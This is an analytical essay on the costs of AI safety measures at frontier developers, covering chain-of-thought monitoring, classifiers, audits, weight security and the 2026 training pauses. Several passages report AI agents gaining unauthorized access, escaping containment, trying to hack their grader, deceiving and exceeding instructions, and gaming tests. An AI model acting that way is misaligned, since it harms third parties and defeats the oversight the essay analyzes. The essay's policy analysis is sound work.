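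A smaller model needs extra inference compute to match a larger one. A developer that instead spends this compute on longer reasoning by the larger model gets a slightly more capable system that is much harder to monitor. In its announcement, OpenAI describes the tax as "slightly reduced capabilities for far more monitorability" and doesn't give a single percentage. That description needs some caution because OpenAI trained each model only once, and one of them did not fit the overall pattern. The capability tests also resembled the models' training, so the capability loss on unfamiliar work could be larger.

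Asking a model follow-up questions about what it has just done may provide some of the same benefit at lower cost. In preliminary experiments by OpenAI, the extra reasoning in the answers made its models easier to monitor. A developer could ask only when something looked suspicious, so most requests would cost nothing extra, much as most traffic never reaches Anthropic's second classifier.

OpenAI has adopted the less demanding part of this approach. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* that the company already monitors the reasoning of its frontier models and of the AI agents it uses internally. This requires compute for the monitor but no change to the model. Replacing a large model with a smaller one that reasons for longer would be a real sacrifice, and in its announcement OpenAI treats this as a step that may become necessary as models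 take on higher-stakes work.

Monitoring also limits how a company can train its models. Guan and colleagues write that OpenAI tries not to put strong training pressure directly on the chain of thought, because the reasoning has to stay informative and readable. Google gave a similar reason in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), writing that penalizing what a model writes in its reasoning can teach it to stop mentioning its shortcuts while it still takes them.

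## What testing, outside audits and security cost

Classifiers and monitors use computing power every time somebody uses a model. Testing a model, letting outsiders audit it and protecting it from theft mostly take people's time, and developers publish much less about what these measures cost.

### Testing for dangerous capabilities

Before a release, a developer's staff test whether the model could, for example, help a novice make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. They write tasks, run the model on them many times and try to bring out abilities that it did not show at first. The developer pays for its own staff and computing power. Outside groups also run some tests. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes this as a way to validate safety claims and protect against blind spots.

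No public figure seems to exist for the money or computing power that a full round of testing takes, and figures for the time are incomplete. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups only days to test some recent models, whereas one tester of GPT-4 had been given six months. These figures are the recollections of anonymous sources.

*Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, covers a one-month period in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. In a separate exercise, one METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. Assuming such a specialist costs $500,000 a year, the labor cost about $29,000.

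Testing is also getting harder. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) says that models now recognize tests and exploit loopholes in them more often, so developers have to do more work to learn as much from them as before.

When a test is inconclusive, a company may have to run safeguards without knowing whether it needs them, and these can cost more than the test. In 2025, several companies added safeguards to new models because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Anthropic turned on stronger protections that May because it could no longer make a good case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, it was still running them and, even after a well-funded randomized trial, had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

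### Outside audits

An outside audit checks a company's reasoning and conduct as well as its model. In May 2026, METR (2026) published a review of one section of an Anthropic risk report. In that section, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing response as a negative one. METR still agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, because later evidence showed that the model could not do such research in key fields.

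METR also drew on material from an earlier review, according to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. That material included answers to more than two dozen questions, a draft of an internal review and five passages missing from the public version of the report under review. Such audits take time from people who understand the reports, and this one ended in public criticism. That criticism is bad for the company, but an audit would do little for a company's credibility if it could never embarrass the company.

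Official estimates exist for some legal requirements, but they are a poor guide to costs at a frontier developer. In its 2021 impact assessment for the EU AI Act, the European Commission estimated that meeting the requirements for a typical "high-risk" system worth €170,000 would cost about €6,000 to €7,000, and verification another €3,000 to €7,500. Together that is roughly 5–9% of the system's value. But "high-risk" refers to uses such as screening job applicants, and the estimate predates the Act's rules for general-purpose models. California's SB 53 applies to frontier developers, but there seems to be no official estimate of what it costs them.

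Estimates like these would understate the alignment tax anyway, because they count only what a law adds. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the companies' safety frameworks served as a foundation for both laws, and that Anthropic's voluntary risk reports contain broadly the same information as the reports SB 53 requires. The law adds little cost for a company that already writes such reports, even if they are expensive to write.

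### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, whatever its competitors did. These "embedded" evaluators would check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks.

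A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR had begun this work and would publish its results. Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) states that the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building the capacity to evaluate models. This is the only large sum that either company has attached to this kind of work, but it is a plan rather than a record of spending, and it does not show the price of a single audit. Anthropic also acknowledges that no settled system exists for funding independent evaluation. It says that evaluators should not depend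 financially on the company they evaluate, which is hard to reconcile with the simplest arrangement, in which the company pays them.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also pledged employee-level access in September. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the program as much more restrictive than Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees, but welcomes the pilots because nobody forced OpenAI to run them. OpenAI presents them as fulfilling a different promise, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose signatories pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

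Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months, or two person-years of work. At the same assumed $500,000 per person per year, the labor would cost about $1 million, not counting computing power.

The developer does not always pay for this labor. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the nonprofit takes no payment for its six-week pilot, although OpenAI covers computing power, devices and workspace. Transluce has to pay its staff from other funds, so part of the audit's cost does not add to OpenAI's alignment tax.

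### Secrecy, staff attention and delay

A company that lets in outside evaluators risks revealing secrets, on top of any fee it pays. It can reduce this risk by controlling what they publish. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could still share its main conclusions and disclose that they depended on redacted evidence.

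Redactions make an audit less of a burden for the company, but also less useful to everyone else. Readers of METR's assessment have to trust METR's judgment on the points where they would most want to see the evidence. They have particular reason to want it here because both METR and Anthropic's own researchers were very uncertain how to interpret it.

OpenAI's terms with Transluce are stricter in some respects. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access. In return, Transluce can report which requests OpenAI declined, and a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings.

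The evaluators also need help from the people who build the models. Under Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo cannot publish something it learned from talking to an OpenAI employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so. Each such finding could therefore take up the time of the employee, the evaluator and whoever at OpenAI has to approve the statement.

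A company can save effort by giving outside auditors less access, but the audit may then be inconclusive. In early December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo's complaint that OpenAI had narrowed the safety pilot. Apollo may be unable to determine whether OpenAI's models can act against users.

Embedding evaluators could reduce delay, however. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that, until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. If the company waits for those results, every extra week of testing postpones the launch. Evaluators who are present during training can do much of their work while the company is still building the model, so a four-month assessment need not postpone the launch by four months. A serious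 problem would still cause a delay, whether evaluators found it during training or afterward.

### Protecting model weights

A model's weights are its learned parameters, and anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The research organization RAND (2024) defined five security levels for protecting weights, each defined by the attackers it should be able to stop. Each level includes the measures from the levels below it.

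| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, access records, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making moderate or untargeted attempts | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees | Software that makes weights hard to copy, sensitive access that needs several people's approval |
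| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Standards still in draft |

The first two levels probably carry a small alignment tax, since they are mostly ordinary good practice and a company gets some of the protections by using a modern cloud provider. A 2026 RAND report on protecting research ideas, which are harder to guard than weights, similarly suggests that most frontier developers may already follow the practices at its lower levels.

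From SL3 upward, the measures start to interfere with research. One example is a limit on how fast data can leave the protected servers. The weights of a frontier model take up terabytes, and a thief could copy a two-terabyte file in about 27 minutes over a connection that carries 1.25 gigabytes a second. If the hardware allows only one megabyte a second, the theft takes 23 days, which gives the company time to notice. But the limit also slows researchers who have a good reason to move large files off those servers.

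Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how much such rules slow researchers down. Suppose they make 1,000 researchers 5% less productive. If each researcher costs $500,000 a year, the lost work is worth $25 million a year. If progress also slows by 5%, the company falls about 18 days further behind an equally matched rival every year, which may worry it more than the money.

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) argue in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* that frontier developers need security standards designed with productivity in mind. Their first draft of a standard for the highest security level concentrates on measures with long lead times, which a company cannot add quickly once it discovers that it needs them.

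Anthropic has also described its current protections, which it calls ASL-3, more in terms of effort than money. According to Williams and Freund, Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of the company's scaling policy, stressed how much work it took to develop and implement them. Much of the security work went into limiting how fast data could leave the company's systems, which may have displaced more routine improvements. The protections also include the classifiers. Teams with other priorities had to build these into the company's products, deal with complaints about false alarms and decide which customers to exempt. Anthropic does not appear to have published how many hours or how much money any of this took.

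Williams and Freund report that Anthropic committed to keeping its ASL-3 protections whatever its competitors do, but now treats SL4 as a recommendation for the whole industry. It has also promised to make a significant effort to match a competitor's more effective protections if it can do so at a similar cost. The first commitment is evidence against the strong form of the claim, as was Anthropic's use of its older, more expensive classifiers. The other two positions support the weak form, because they make adoption depend on a measure's cost and on whether rivals bear it too.

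Companies have a commercial reason to prevent theft of their model weights, because a competitor that obtained them would save the cost of training. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, from the policy think tank IFP, argues that this incentive is too weak, because a company's peacetime profits do not suffer if a foreign government secretly tampers with its model to exploit it in a war. Protection against criminals and rivals has a large private benefit, but much of the benefit of stopping a state goes to other people. Companies therefore have the least commercial reason to adopt the most demanding security levels, which are meant to stop states and carry the highest alignment tax.

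### Money or time

Evaluation is cheap compared with what frontier developers spend on computing power. Anthropic's planned $1 billion for evaluation comes to $200 million a year, while its commitments for computing power total about $800 billion. Even if it spread those commitments over 20 years, its annual spending on evaluation would be 0.5% of its annual spending on computing power.

The amount Anthropic plans to spend on evaluation each year would be a larger burden for a smaller developer. It is about equal to the reported cost of training Gemini Ultra, one of Google's leading models in 2024, which RAND cites as nearly $200 million. Much of the work of designing tests and securing a data center is the same however many customers a company has, so these measures take a larger share of a small company's budget.

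For the largest developers, most of the cost comes from delay. Delaying a model that earns $50 million a month by six weeks would cost about $69 million, or about 69 times the assumed cost of Apollo's labor at OpenAI. Hiring twice as many evaluators would be worthwhile if it shortened the delay by even one day. But more evaluators will not always shorten it, because they need access and answers from the same few employees. Money may also not be enough to reach SL5, the top security level, which Karnofsky says is not yet possible.

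Some spending now could save time later. IFP recommends developing the tools for SL5 without necessarily deploying them all at once. This would cost money immediately but would not slow research until somebody turned the protections on. A company that waited until it needed them would have to choose between running a dangerous model with weak security and stopping work while it improved that security.

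## What delays, restricted releases and pauses cost

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some frontier training for safety reasons, and Anthropic later postponed its next major model. Time is usually the greatest loss for a frontier developer, because it can't use money to recover the weeks its rivals have spent improving their models.

### What a six-week delay costs

A company that delays a model loses sales and may also keep paying for computers it isn't using. If it rents a training cluster for $5 billion a year, leaving the cluster idle for six weeks wastes about $575 million.

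In practice, the company would probably use many of those computers for other work. In September 2026, OpenAI was so short of computing power that it temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan, as Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. A company with more demand than it can serve can recover part of the cost of a pause by using its training computers to serve customers.

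A delay also lets rivals get ahead. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) estimates that the length of task AI models can handle, mostly in software, doubles about every 3.6 months. METR measures a task's length by the time a skilled person needs for it, and looks for the length at which a model succeeds half the time. Six weeks is about 1.38 months, so

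1.38 / 3.6 ≈ 0.38 doublings

2^0.38 ≈ 1.3

While the company waits, the tasks its rivals' models can handle become about 1.3 times as long. If the rivals' models reach 27-hour tasks, the longest METR reports for public models, the delayed company's models can still only handle tasks of about 21 hours.

This calculation assumes that the trend continues, that the company was level with its rivals, and that a six-week delay postpones all its later models by six weeks. The company might make up some of the time by preparing a better training run while it waits. The result also depends on how fast the field is moving. If the doubling time were seven months, six weeks would correspond to a factor of only 1.15.

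Leike thought that a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive. On METR's trend, a delay of about 17 days puts a company 10% behind in task length. The two percentages are not equivalent, though, because a customer whose tasks take an hour may not notice whether a model can handle tasks of 21 hours or 27.

The company also has to do without the new model in its own research. In his September essay, Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors. Suppose a new model would make a company's research 1.5 times as fast, but the company waits w days before using it for that purpose. The wait sets its research back by

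w × (1 − 1/1.5) = w/3

or about 5 days for a 14-day wait and 30 days for a 90-day wait. If the model made research three times as fast, the 14-day wait would cost more than 9 days. The more AI contributes to research, the closer the loss comes to the full length of the wait.

### Keeping a model from customers

A company that restricts a model's release gives up sales but can still use the model itself. In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available because it was much more capable than earlier models. According to the system card, Anthropic gave a limited set of partners access for defensive cybersecurity and planned to use its findings to design safeguards for later models. About two months later, it released Claude Fable 5 to the public with much broader safeguards.

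Some models may never reach customers. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's August 2026 report describes a model "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5" that the company intended only for internal use. If that model speeds up Anthropic's research, the company loses revenue by keeping it from customers but doesn't fall behind its competitors.

Restricting a release does not reduce the dangers of using the model inside the company. OpenAI has paused internal use of a model built for long tasks after incidents in which it worked around the company's controls. Pausing internal use is a larger sacrifice than restricting a release, because the company loses the model's help with its own work.

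### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's scaling policy offers some of the clearest support for the claim that companies reject safety measures that are too burdensome. In the first version, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. According to Williams and Freund, 11 other companies later adopted similar frameworks. On February 24, 2026, Anthropic released a new version without the promise.

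Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that if it slowed down while others did not, less responsible companies could take the lead, and it would lose its ability to do safety research. One executive told *Time*, in a remark quoted by Semafor, that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

The second reason concerned honesty about risk. Under the old policy, the company could have to adopt very costly safeguards or even pause if it found that a model had crossed a capability threshold, so it had an incentive not to report such a finding. Test results are often ambiguous, and the people who decide how to read them are under pressure to avoid a reading that would stop the company's most important project. A promise with a very high alignment tax can therefore make a company's own risk assessments less reliable.

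The policy also lowered Anthropic's default standard of protection. Previously, Anthropic started from a high standard and could lower it if competitors did not meet it. Now it adopts measures stronger than its default if other companies do or if it has a clear lead. This is why protection against state hackers (SL4) became a recommendation for the whole industry, and why Anthropic's promise to match a rival's better safeguards applies only when the cost is similar.

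These changes are good evidence of how Anthropic weighs the drawbacks of pausing, but weaker evidence of how it acts. The company did not end a pause, and it kept its existing safeguards. The promise had also always had exceptions. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor racing toward catastrophe. The next major version widened the exception to cover any developer that was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause.

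They see some value in the admission. Anthropic could have kept the promise and then used the exception, but that would have encouraged it to argue that it was adding little to the risk even when it was adding a lot. But they worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

### The summer pauses

Within six months, both Anthropic and OpenAI had paused some of their training anyway. OpenAI's pause came after its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an internal test in July. Amodei describes a swarm of agents that attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them.

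OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026) gives a second reason. Early evidence suggested that Astra, a forthcoming model, might be good enough at hacking to reach the "Critical" level in the company's safety framework.

For two weeks, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and error, on the latest models it intended to release. Right after the Hugging Face incident, it had also stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It reviewed these projects one by one before letting them resume, giving priority to safety research. Smaller training runs continued. In mid-August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run and a significant number of projects involving Astra were still on hold.

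OpenAI said the new security requirements caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no total. It estimated that its expanded monitoring takes roughly 20% as much compute as the inference being monitored, close to the 23.7% overhead of Anthropic's first classifiers for chemical weapons. OpenAI accepted the monitoring overhead on training and testing that customers never see, so it could not have been responding to complaints about the product.

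Anthropic's pause also followed incidents, which are described in its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). On July 30, the company reported that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems in three cases. A mistake in an outside evaluator's test environment had let them reach the internet. On August 4, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions online during a separate test. In both sets of tests, the models were deliberately running without their cybersecurity safeguards.

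Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic stopped outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and briefly stopped its own. The company also suspended the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks. Most reinforcement learning had resumed by August 31.

In early April, Anthropic began moving many employees, including about 150 product engineers, to work on security, reliability and privacy. The company describes this work as "superseding other work (including research) where necessary", in a passage quoted by Gizmodo.

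### OpenAI's September pause and canceled model

On September 20, an OpenAI research model found a gap in the filters that were supposed to keep it off the internet, and used it to ask an outside chatbot for help with a research question. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the model ran for another two and a half hours before somebody stopped it.

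OpenAI then suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models, as well as any use of them with tools. It had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and fixed the flaws the agents found. According to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), training resumed on October 1. On METR's trend, the length of tasks that AI models can complete grows by a factor of about 1.07 over the 11 days of the pause. OpenAI also lost at least part of the computing power it had used on the model that escaped, because it decided to replace that model with a fresh training run.

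On September 28, during the pause, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. OpenAI's head of safety systems said the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what people asked it to do without checking back with them (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

OpenAI gave up a good deal of capability when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, writes that people expected the model to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, particularly at working without human help. But OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more GPT-6 models the week before, so it still had new products to sell. Epoch AI published test results for a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on November 17 in *How good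 are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), so OpenAI's customers waited at most about seven weeks longer for a better model.

A model that lies about its work and exceeds its instructions is also a bad product, especially if its main attraction is that it can work alone. Some customers would have noticed, and some might have sued. The cancellation shows that OpenAI will cancel a release when a model's faults are serious enough, but not that it would do so for a fault that would harm only people who aren't its customers.

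### Anthropic's November delay

On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the pretraining of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). It may extend the delay if it has not made enough progress by January (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*).

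Reports differ on what Anthropic postponed. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models, whereas Rojas and others describe a delay in training. A company that holds back a finished model loses sales immediately. If it postpones pretraining, it loses sales months later, when the new model would have gone on sale, and its current models remain available in the meantime.

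Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical employees to safety and security work, on top of dozens it had already moved. If each employee costs $500,000 a year, 100 cost $50 million. Losing their research is probably the larger sacrifice, because they come mainly from the teams that make Anthropic's models more capable and efficient.

Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that the company calls this wait experimental. Anthropic can still use the new model for safety research during the wait. If such a model made capability research 1.5 times as fast and Anthropic trained four of them a year, the waits would set that research back by about 19 days a year.

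### Delays that governments impose

These pauses were voluntary, since none was made in response to a law or an official order. In 2026, by contrast, a government order cut off access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic apologized to its customers and said it believed the order was based on a misunderstanding. It objected that applying the same standard to every frontier developer would essentially halt all new releases.

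The order is not evidence of what Anthropic would have chosen to do. It may still affect voluntary adoption, because a company that fears being cut off has a commercial reason to add safeguards beforehand.

Delays that a government requests are harder to classify as voluntary or involuntary. A company that could legally refuse acts voluntarily when it agrees, but it may agree only because it expects the government to order the delay otherwise. Such a delay is weak evidence of how long the company would wait without the government's involvement.

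### Why the companies accepted the cost

The strong form of the claim cannot easily explain the pauses of 2026, because both companies gave up time when no law required it. The weak form can explain them if the companies also had more to gain from pausing than before.

Incidents probably made the difference in the summer and in September. Before the Hugging Face breach, a company could treat a rogue AI agent as an unlikely danger that would mostly hurt other people. Afterward, OpenAI faced a Senate investigation, and by late October it had informed more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents. In the decision rule from the argument about competition, both the chance of another incident and the company's share of the loss had gone up.

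Some of the work would have been worth doing even for a company that cared only about its products. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that both companies traced the problem partly to their reinforcement learning environments, which can reward models for cheating. Cheating also makes a model less useful to customers, so the pauses partly resemble ordinary quality control.

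This explanation doesn't cover the November delay, which Amodei said was not a response to any incident. But Anthropic was under other kinds of pressure. Several prominent safety researchers had recently broken with the company. Days before its stock market debut on November 19, a coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab, and more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters on the day of the debut. A delay could help the company keep worried employees and repair its reputation. Outsiders can't tell how much this mattered compared with sincere concern about the next model.

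Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement of the delay. This is weak evidence against the premise that investors move their money to companies that skip safety measures. But rumors had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in breaking encryption, and some investors may have been responding to those rumors.

Anthropic could also afford to wait. It had just raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). A company with that much money and a leading model can lose six weeks without running short of cash or becoming irrelevant. A smaller developer that is already six months behind might lose its remaining customers. The pauses of 2026 therefore show what two very rich companies will do near the front of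 the race, but they are little evidence of what the rest of the industry would do.

### Whether rivals follow

A pause puts a company at less of a disadvantage if its rivals pause too. OpenAI and Anthropic had overlapping pauses in August. OpenAI announced its pause first, days after Anthropic had argued that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary for its most capable models, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had suspended some training after its July incidents. That suspension may therefore have begun before OpenAI's announcement, in which case Anthropic was responding to its own problems and not following a rival.

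Employees may have influenced both companies. More than 1,100 people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, to ask the US government to help create a way to slow AI development if necessary. Some people in the industry saw the summer pauses as a direct result of the letter. Google DeepMind and Meta, whose employees also signed, do not appear to have announced comparable pauses.

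Amodei believes that one company's example can change what others do. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. After a few recruits do this, he writes, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He also writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission. He writes from experience inside the company, but he has an obvious interest in the conclusion. A company also gives up much less by copying a practice that attracts recruits than by copying a six-week delay.

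The reaction to the November delay was mixed. On the same day, OpenAI's leaders published an essay proposing shared safety standards and limits on how intelligent AI systems should become. They do not appear to have announced a matching delay, though only a few days have passed.

Companies could reduce the cost of slowing down by agreeing to do it together. At a staff meeting in September, Altman discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rival developers, but Siddiqui reports that agreement may be difficult. An agreement could also create legal problems, because competition law restricts deals between rivals. TechSpot reports that Altman's support for Amodei's call to slow down had already helped prompt an antitrust lawsuit.

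### Whether the restraint will last

The companies have not committed to pausing again. Amodei describes Anthropic's recent measures as first steps that he hopes to formalize over time. He still considers stopping or pausing AI development as a whole "both infeasible and undesirable", although he writes that Anthropic would stop if it believed that nobody could build AI safely. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the summer pauses were a good first step but that the industry needed predictable, verifiable limits on its pace, "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

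*Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (OpenAI, 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Under such a rule, a run would stop unless the company could justify continuing. Ideally, the documentation would be as thorough as the safety arguments used in other dangerous industries, but OpenAI calls this an aspiration and is still working on the framework.

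If AI makes research even faster, each week of delay will put a company further behind. The memory of the 2026 incidents may also fade if no new ones occur. But more capable models could cause worse incidents, which would give companies more reason to wait.

Comparing what Anthropic proposes for the industry with what it is trying alone gives a rough idea of how much competition limits it. Amodei suggests that the whole industry wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait by itself. If the model makes research 1.5 times as fast, the proposed rule would set each company back 20 to 30 days, while the 14-day wait would set Anthropic back about 5.

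## Does adoption follow cost?

Two rich companies that paused for a few weeks are a small sample. If the alignment tax decides adoption, measures with a low tax should be common across the industry and those with a high tax should be rare.

The nine measures below run roughly from lowest to highest alignment tax. The fourth column lists developers that appear to have used each measure without being legally required to.

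| Measure | Kind of tax | Rough size | Who uses it voluntarily | Does law now require it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | Development, offset by better performance | Negative overall | Standard across the industry | No |
| Marking AI-made images | Development | Close to zero | Google, Meta, OpenAI | Yes, in the EU and China |
| Publishing a whistleblower policy | Development | Probably a few weeks of staff time | Anthropic, OpenAI | California requires an internal reporting channel, not publication |
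| Hidden watermark in text | Lost customers | No measurable loss of quality; loss of customers unknown | Google | Yes, in the EU; China requires labels |
| Training models to refuse harmful requests | Performance | Small to moderate | Nearly all, to very different degrees | Partly, in China |
| Testing for dangerous abilities | Development and delay | Weeks of specialist work; no published total | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI; Meta and xAI less thoroughly | Yes, in the EU, for the most capable models |
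| Classifiers for dangerous requests | Performance | 23.7% more compute in 2025, about 1% in 2026, plus refusals | At least Anthropic and OpenAI | Not specifically |
| Human uplift trials | Development and delay | No published total | Nobody, for the flagship models of early 2026 | No |
| Pausing frontier training | Delay | 11 days to several weeks | Anthropic, OpenAI | No |

(A human uplift trial measures how much better people do at a dangerous task when a model helps them.)

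The strong form of the claim is false. Companies adopted expensive measures that no law required, such as Anthropic's early classifiers and the training pauses, while most developers skipped the whistleblower policy, which costs almost nothing. The weak form is harder to judge from the table, which deliberately includes awkward cases, so counting its rows can't show how closely adoption follows cost in general.

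### Company scorecards

The broadest comparison of developers is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, gathered evidence on nine companies up to June 3, 2026, covering 37 indicators in six domains. It drew mainly on public documents, plus a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts graded the companies in the domains they knew best and averaged their grades.

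Anthropic came first with a C+, or 2.66 points on a scale where an A is worth 4. OpenAI (2.28) and Google DeepMind (2.01) each got a C, and Meta got a D+ (1.32). Two Chinese developers, Z.ai (0.88) and Alibaba Cloud (0.87), each got a D−. xAI (0.65), China's DeepSeek (0.47) and France's Mistral (0.33) failed.

If we convert the letter grades to points and average them over the nine companies, information sharing gets 1.6 and existential safety, which covers plans and research for controlling very powerful AI, gets 0.4. This fits the weak form, since publishing a document costs far less than learning to control a superintelligence. Governance does not fit, because it includes whistleblower protection, which is inexpensive, yet its average of 1.0 is no better than that of risk assessment, which takes weeks of specialist work. These comparisons are rough because the experts judged each domain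 by its own standard. The grades for existential safety may also be low because nobody yet knows how to control such systems, however much a company spends.

The differences between companies fit the claim that adoption follows cost less well than the differences between domains do. Alibaba could easily afford to write a safety framework but has not published one, while five of the other companies have.

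*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found an even wider gap. It gave 13 developers scores out of 100 for how much they disclose about matters such as training data, risks and effects on society. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14. The average was 40, lower than the year before (Stanford University, *Transparency in AI is on the decline*, 2025). Seven companies submitted their own reports, and the researchers compiled reports for the other six, including Anthropic and xAI (Stanford CRFM, *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers*). Some of the gap may therefore reflect how much each company helped the researchers.

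Answering the same questions should take each company a similar amount of staff time, so the tax alone cannot explain a difference of 81 points. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* concludes that transparency depends mainly on each company's priorities, not on industry-wide incentives. But one result in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* suggests that incentives matter too. The four companies that sell to other businesses got about five times as many points as the rest for disclosing what went into their models. Business customers may ask for this information before they sign a contract. These companies may also have less to hide, for example if they trained on data unlikely to get them sued.

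The largest developers scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid the embarrassment of a very low score but gain little from scoring highest.

### Cheap measures that most companies skip

A whistleblower policy tells employees how they can report a safety problem and how the company will protect them from retaliation. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had published one by June 2026. Google DeepMind and Meta had disclosed parts of their arrangements.

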